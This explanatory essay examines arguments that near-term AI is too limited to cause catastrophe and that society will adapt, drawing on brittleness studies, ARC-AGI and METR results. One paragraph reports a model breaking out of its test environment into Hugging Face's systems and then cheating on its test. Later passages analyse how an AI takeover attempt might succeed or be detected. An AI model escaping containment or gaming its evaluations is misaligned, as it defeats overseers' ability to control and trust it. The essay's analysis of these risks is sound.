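# The case that near-term AI is too limited to cause catastrophe and that society will learn to defend itself

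## What are the two arguments, and who makes them?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of systems that a society depends on, such as its electricity supply. Many people who know the technology well don't expect such a catastrophe in the next few years, mostly because of two arguments. The limitation argument is that AI systems of the next few years will lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The adaptation argument is that society will build adequate defences as it gains experience with AI. People often treat the two as one argument, but they rest on different claims, and different evidence counts against each.

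*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both people worried about AI and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential risk" for human extinction. The distinction matters when reading sceptics, because a catastrophe can kill millions and still fall far short of extinction, and some of the best-known critics of extinction talk accept that AI could kill a great many people.

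AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, an accident or misalignment. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who had a system meant for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. An accident happens without ill will, when a system in charge of something dangerous malfunctions or meets a situation that nobody tested. In misalignment, a system acts against its operators. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor separate misalignment from accidents in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. A misaligned system works as its makers designed it or as its user commanded, but the design or the command failed to capture what they wanted.

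Most of the debate concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer has it predict the next fragment of a word throughout vast amounts of text, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to make the correct fragment more likely. Later, people or other models grade its answers, or a computer checks them where it can, as in mathematics and programming. The developer then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Software gives the model a task, carries out each command the model produces, such as a web search or a line of code, returns the result, and repeats the process until the task is complete.

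### The limitation argument

Its premises are these:

1. A catastrophe by way of AI requires certain abilities, such as planning over long periods, coping with situations nobody prepared for, or giving a would-be attacker expertise that the attacker lacks.
2. Current AI systems lack those abilities.
3. The systems of the next few years will lack them too.

People usually support premise 2 by arguing that AI models are brittle. A brittle system performs well on familiar cases but fails on cases that differ from them in ways a person would handle, and a model whose skill comes from adjustment to past examples seems likely to have this weakness. In the 2023 *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described the models of the day as very impressive but also "easily fooled", prone to inventing falsehoods and sometimes unable to work out what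 causes what. They were judging the generation of GPT-4. Because premise 2 is about current models, it has to be reassessed with each new generation.

Premise 3 is a forecast and needs a reason of its own; otherwise it is premise 2 with a later date on it. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, offers one. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun told a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI which depends on learned information does not understand the real world well enough. Robots, on this view, need an entirely new kind of system that reads its surroundings and predicts the next action as a person does. This is a claim about design, so a few more good test scores would not refute it. (LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is a bet on such systems.)

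The abilities AI needs under premise 1 depend heavily on how the catastrophe happens. An accident requires hardly any. Richards and colleagues point out that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions by behaving unexpectedly, and that a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to do so. In misuse, a person supplies much of the ability the AI lacks. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI "cannot operate without supervision", but an attacker can supervise it. Even a sound limitation argument is therefore most reassuring about misalignment and offers very little reassurance about accidents.

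Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argued in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in 2026, that computers have no wishes or goals beyond their instructions. As evidence, Kaplan cited an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled the relevant safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks. Once out, the model cheated on its test and reported the results.

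Kaplan denies the first step of the case for worry that Grace (2022) laid out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. That case holds that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that systems with bad goals could take control of the future. Grace found gaps in that argument too. For example, a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without seizing every means to it. Still, the Hugging Face break-in fits the definition of misalignment about as well as it fits Kaplan's thesis. The model had no agenda of its own, and in carrying out its instructions it did something that presumably nobody at either company wanted.

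### The adaptation argument

This one has four premises:

1. AI capabilities, and the use people make of them, grow gradually.
2. Gradual growth gives people experience of AI's failures and abuses while the damage is still small.
3. That experience leads them to build defences.
4. The defences arrive before the worst harm does.

Adaptation here means reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a small example from finance in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices. The crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, and no ban on the algorithms was needed.

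Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) briefly restate their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the long series of steps between a laboratory advance and its deployment gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to intervene. Premise 1 makes one claim about capabilities and another about use. Narayanan and Kapoor need only the claim about use, because on their account diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use, takes decades however fast research goes. But criminal gangs may not adopt new tools as slowly as hospitals do.

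Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A society can learn the right lesson too late, and some harms may have no smaller version to learn from.

### How the arguments come apart

Narayanan accepts the adaptation argument and rejects the limitation argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and said of himself and Kapoor, "We're not AI skeptics." In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) showed the distinction in a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habit, that stand between a capability and its effects. They put many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's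 strongest critics high on power and low on bottlenecks, and put themselves high on both.

It is just as coherent to hold the reverse, that near-term AI is too limited to cause catastrophe but society may not learn to defend itself, and Gary Marcus comes close to this view. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for many years that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, but accepted that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. He has little faith that defences will appear unprompted. PBS News (2026) summarised his view of letting companies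 police themselves in its title, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his warning that AI will cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks are insufficient.

The two arguments conflict slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders find software flaws before attackers can exploit them, but an AI too brittle to attack anything would also be poor at defence. Their case also relies partly on AI having limits. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They also expected AI to be much easier to control if it never becomes much more capable than people working with AI. If those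 predictions are wrong, their case is weaker, though their argument that AI will diffuse slowly would remain.

### Who has held them, and who has moved

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave a much-repeated early version of the limitation argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem could arise one day but is too far off to be worth anyone's time. It held up as a forecast about the years that followed, but it doesn't help anyone decide when the problem has become close enough to worry about.

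The argument became a public dispute on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner. They proposed building institutions that reduce present risks and can address new ones as people learn more, which was already close to the adaptation argument.

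The *Noema* essay contained both arguments. Richards and colleagues described the limits of existing models and the "natural checkpoints" on any path to extinction. An AI that could do without people would first need automated mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations, and people would notice these being built.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is also a sceptic, but for a different reason. In an April 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Mitchell called the destruction of humanity by AI very unlikely and speculative, and doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This doubt concerns what such a system would want, so it does not depend on any premise about what machines cannot do.

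LeCun was dismissing these fears by 2023 at the latest and has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him after a series of incidents with rogue agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed the incidents on leaky test environments. In Seoul he argued both that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually across many fields. But according to 박, he now says that AI merely replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception for anyone worried about misuse, since cyberattacks rely on software.

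Narayanan and Kapoor have moved further. Their newsletter was called *AI Snake Oil* until September 2025, and their index of essays includes one from June 2024 subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." When they renamed the newsletter, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. In a talk in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, and gave as an example recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This is only a partial qualification, since he said in the same talk that he was not losing much sleep over the prospect, and he was still making the case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Even so, measuring progress towards self-improvement is now first on the research agenda of STABL,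 which Kapoor and colleagues founded in November, and they want the measurements partly as an early warning.

### Why the arguments appeal

Predictions about AI have a poor record. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards thinking machines in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened. But they also describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, published predictions in 2021 that proved "eerily accurate" about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society. That example gives some reason to trust the adaptation argument more and the limitation argument somewhat less.

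False alarms also divert effort from other problems. Richards and colleagues observe that governments pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can attend to only so many problems; societies spend little on deflecting asteroids for the same reason. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the scenario outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. The objection works against reasoning of that form but has much less force against catastrophic risk, where the loss is finite. A 1 per cent chance of ten million deaths, for example, comes to 100,000 expected deaths, an estimate that people can dispute and compare with the expected harm from other problems.

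Other critics think the alarm itself does damage. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, and that discussing it becomes very harmful only when it dominates the conversation. Lazar and colleagues worried that the executives calling for regulation would use it to entrench their own power. Kaplan fears that a ban on advanced AI might prevent the development of vaccines. However, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is weaker than its popularity suggests. Swoboda and colleagues broke it into steps and found no evidence for one of the main ones, that such talk drives investment and hype. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment.

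Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that compromise is difficult because a precaution that helps under one picture of AI can do harm under the other. Nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain a powerful capability, might help contain a superintelligent system. If AI is an ordinary technology, the same policy concentrates the market in a few firms and lowers resilience, which is a society's capacity to adapt, absorb harm and recover. Encouraging open-source AI builds resilience if they are right, but could release a system that nobody can control if they are wrong.

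## Do AI systems fail when a problem is unlike their training?

The limitation argument rests largely on the claim that current AI systems are brittle. Theory gives a good reason to expect language models to be brittle, and researchers found a lot of brittleness between 2023 and 2025. The models of late 2026 are much less brittle, though the problem remains.

### Why prediction might lead to guessing

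*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the theoretical reason why language models might fail on problems unlike their training. It studies a language model as a biologist studies an animal, by asking what problem shaped it. People get lower back pain partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a language model was shaped by predicting the next word of internet text, so it does arithmetic by predicting words, and its original task may interfere.

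Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding. But a language model looks for the most probable output given its input, and by Bayes' rule that is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate decoding fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. A system with a perfect grasp of the cipher would give every wrong decoding a zero for fit, so the second factor would not matter. A neural network only approximates the fit, so several wrong decodings score slightly above zero, and a common sentence can then beat the correct one. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors, only that its errors should look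 as if it did. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is far more common online because people use it to hide spoilers.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. On a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable jumble of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It went wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31, though a person who can do the first calculation can do the second.

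McCoy and colleagues argue only that unlikely answers are harder for a language model than likely ones, not that a model can never produce them. They mostly asked for the answer outright, without letting the model work step by step. They also set aside the training that follows next-word prediction. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers have since trained models heavily on problems where a computer checks the answer and a fluent wrong answer gets no reward.

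### Distribution shift in a hospital

Any system that learns from examples, whether or not it predicts words, can suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the cases it meets in use. A system that has learned a general method can keep working as long as the method applies, but one that has learned a pattern that merely accompanied the right answers will fail when the pattern stops accompanying them. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because developers usually test on a held-back part of the same data, which contains the same misleading pattern.

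Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a tool in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous inflammatory response to infection. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The tool missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported.

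Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, attribute the failure to a leak in the data the tool used, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do this when they suspect sepsis, so the data made the tool look accurate during development, but a warning that depends on the doctor's own suspicion comes too late to help. Singh gives a broader explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases, though hospitals use these codes inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The tool therefore learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say only that the antibiotics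 data "may have contributed", so the leak is a likely cause but probably not the only one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, but the first version of Epic's tool was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model.

The tool's accuracy also varied by hospital, and was lower in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Scores in the outside tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* ranged from 47 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 83 per cent, on the same scale as Michigan's 63 per cent.

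Hospitals can tune the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, where it scored between 82 and 92 per cent and beat the first version at every one. But at a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, at least 74 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Retraining on local data helps, but somebody has to discover the failure first, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

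### Early tests of language models

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found a gap in GPT-4's recall that would be surprising in a person. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the famous child from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. Next-word prediction explains this well, because training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely to follow his but does not make his more likely to follow hers. Models could reverse the statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how they had stored the fact.

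Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied even though the problems were still solved the same way. When they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. In one problem about picking kiwis, a remark that five of them were smaller than average led models to subtract five.

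Researchers still build on those problems, but even a recent study of brittleness may not cover recent models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) expands the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests. The models it evaluates include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were far behind the best models by then.

### The Illusion of Thinking

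The best-known paper of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that an experimenter can make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

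Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry it out.

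Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that needs 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and so were rare in the models' training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month (and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing). Lawsen had three main objections:

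- Models can produce only so much text at once. Some stopped partway through a long Tower of Hanoi solution and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team had set such puzzles and marked the models down for failing them.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, four models did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

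The Apple researchers answered in a revised version. They dropped the puzzles that Lawsen had correctly called impossible, but pointed out that models were mostly failing from three pairs on. Their argument about output limits is stronger than Lawsen's. By his own calculation, at ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks, yet the collapse began at 7 or 8. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was running out of space would stop early rather than make an illegal move. Code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so a model could write the program from memory.

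An independent replication partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the obstacle. It still struggled at around 8 disks. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with two-seat boats, the type on which the Apple team's models had failed at three pairs. The hard cases were four or five pairs with three seats, where very few sequences of moves work. A scarcity of examples on the web may explain the earlier failure, but it was not a lasting barrier.

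The Tower of Hanoi result may be due to the length of the task rather than its unfamiliarity. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a version with randomly relabelled disks, which makes a memorised solution useless. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. A model that gets each token right 99.99 per cent of the time, for example, has only about a 37 per cent chance of producing 10,000 correct tokens in a row.

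Apple also deliberately excluded tools because it wanted to measure reasoning. Tools make a large difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers let two small Qwen3 models run code on problems unlike their training, then removed that ability. Accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4 per cent, no better than chance, and further attempts did not restore it. Removing tools is reasonable in a test of reasoning, but anyone using AI to do harm would keep them available.

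### Learning games without instructions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to make memorising useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. The best score in a 2020 competition was about 20 per cent, achieved by a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during 2024.

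Then reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's o3 reached 53 per cent at its medium setting. A harder version of the test followed in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 3 per cent on it that May, too low to distinguish from luck. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the harder version.

Those gains are weaker evidence than they look. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, noticed that Gemini 3 referred to colours by the test's own number code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation concludes that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the correct solutions. After enough of this training, a new puzzle would not differ much from those the model had already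 seen.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The private games differ deliberately from the public ones, and ten people tried each game to confirm that beginners can solve it. Scoring depends on how many moves a model needs compared with a person:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², with the ratio capped at 1.15.

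If a person finishes a level in 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored less. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of moves. Finishing a level at that limit would earn about 4 per cent, so those models were finishing very few levels. In November, on the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. Because the formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, a model could score 70 per cent by finishing every level with about 19 per cent more moves than the human baseline, or by playing most games perfectly and failing the rest.

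Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but that score deserves less weight because the software around a model can reflect a lot of human ingenuity. In the foundation's early trials, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it used software that researchers had built with other games in mind, but it still scored 0 on another game with the same software.

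The standard scores are enough to overturn the claim, which the March results had supported, that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game from scratch. They do not show whether the models now cope better with novelty in general or whether developers trained them on similar games. The foundation can keep its private games secret, but it cannot stop a developer from training on thousands of imitations. If such training explains the scores, part of the limitation argument still holds, because a catastrophe might require abilities that no developer has trained for. Even so, any particular gap may not last, since a gap this wide closed in eight months.

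### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because a proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI has also used AI to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

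So the strongest form of the brittleness claim, that these systems can only repeat and lightly rearrange what people have already worked out, is wrong, but a weaker form holds. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and the field has an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. The foundation finds this strange, since human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in the same way. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Its literature is vast, its problems are precisely defined, and a system can make any number of failed attempts without harm because the proof checker rejects them.

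The paths to catastrophe differ in how quickly and exactly they provide feedback. An attacker can run hostile code against a copy of the target and see at once whether it works, so cyberattack resembles mathematics in this respect. (LeCun's exception for mathematics and software development covers similar tasks.) Somebody developing a pathogen has to wait for laboratory results. An AI system trying to take control of a society would have no copy to practise on and no checker to tell it which plan was correct. If current models depend on exact feedback, the limitation argument is weakest for cyberattack and considerably stronger for a takeover.

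### What current models still get wrong

Some recent studies find that strong models still fail on problems unlike their training. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The researchers deleted some of the examples and gave the damaged puzzles to three leading models. Some answers contradicted the remaining text, so the models could not have derived them from it. The models may have remembered the published solutions or fallen back on habits from better-known languages, and the study does not distinguish between the two.

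The broadest test of current models is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new tasks and kept only those that at least one model from earlier in the year had got wrong. Each original task had three variations with the same logic. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4 per cent. People scored 90.8 per cent on the originals.

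About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of vision. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, the failure McCoy and colleagues would have predicted. These were less than 1 per cent of all answers, although only some of the tasks contained such a trap. People fall for these traps too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four human testers named a real treaty.

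If models lacked the method for a type of task, a model that failed one task would tend to fail the other three in its group. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. When a leading model made errors in a group, it usually made them on a single task and got the other three right on every attempt. But different models often failed the same task. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, while the other three variations caused few errors. Purely random errors would not cluster like that. Whatever the cause, these shared errors mean that one company's model will catch fewer of another's mistakes than their individual scores suggest.

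## Does unreliability keep an AI system from doing catastrophic harm?

An AI system that handles most single tasks well can still be bad at long projects, because every step is another chance to go wrong. Most ways of deliberately causing a catastrophe are long projects. Someone who wanted to cut off a country's electricity would have to break into many networks, learn how each one works, stay hidden for weeks and then attack nearly all of them at once, and a mistake at any stage could ruin the rest. AI might be able to help with each stage and still be too unreliable to complete them all. This version of the limitation argument is compatible with AI models being very capable, so many of the results that refuted simpler versions don't apply to it.

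### How errors compound

Yann LeCun put the argument into a formula in talks in 2023. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun treated each token of a chatbot's answer as a step. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 500-token answer has a less than 1 per cent chance of containing no errors. Because this chance shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, for any error rate above zero, LeCun concluded that the design itself was at fault. The same formula applies to an agent if each action counts as a step.

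The argument that errors compound across steps assumes that errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, and that nobody corrects them. Agents routinely violate the second assumption. When an agent's program crashes, for example, the agent gets the error message and can write another version.

An agent that completes each step of a ten-step project 80 per cent of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of getting through all ten at the first attempt. Allowing three tries at each step would raise that chance to about 92 per cent without making the agent more skilful, provided that it can tell when a try has failed and that failed tries do no damage. All three tries at a step would fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so the agent would complete each step 99.2 per cent of the time and all ten with probability 0.992¹⁰.

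### When another try does not help

The jump from 11 to 92 per cent happens only if failures are due to luck. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at four-fifths of the kinds of step and always fails at the rest. A random ten-step project still has an 11 per cent chance of success, but extra tries don't help, because an agent that fails once will fail at the same step every time.

A failure can also end the project outright, if it alerts the victim or if nobody notices it and later steps build on it. If half of all failures are like this, each try has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that the agent can recover from. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1² × 0.8, or 88.8 per cent, and the ten-step project succeeds only about 30 per cent of the time.

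Slow or expensive attempts matter less when the success rate is high. If each attempt at a step has an 80 per cent chance of success, an agent needs 12 or 13 attempts on average to complete ten steps, so at one attempt a month the project takes about a year. If the chance is 20 per cent, the agent needs about 50 attempts, which take more than four years, and in that time the money may run out or the police may intervene.

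So retrying helps most in cyberattack, where feedback is quick and tends to be clearer for attackers than for defenders, and less in laboratory work, where much of the skill is tacit. A misaligned system trying to take control would have the least room for error, since a failed attempt could alert the people able to shut it down. (They might also mistake it for an ordinary malfunction.)

### How long a task can agents complete?

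METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, publishes the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five. Neither figure measures how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

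In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and calls the 80 per cent figure more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours at 50 per cent in early 2026, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR first estimated its 80 per cent horizon at about an hour.

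These numbers are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the test had few tasks long enough to be hard for it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. Cotra puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year, and more recent accounts put it at one every four months.

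An attacker who gets only one chance at each step needs far more than 80 per cent reliability. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But its curve has a simple form, which gives a rough idea. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of the task, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons imply that k is about 0.8, which would put its 99 per cent horizon at around 30 seconds. The true figure could be quite different. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement,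 while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a great deal.

METR's results also show that only some failures are due to chance. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited tries and a clear sign of failure, it would have completed about two-thirds of them. Retrying therefore helps, but much less than in the ten-step example.

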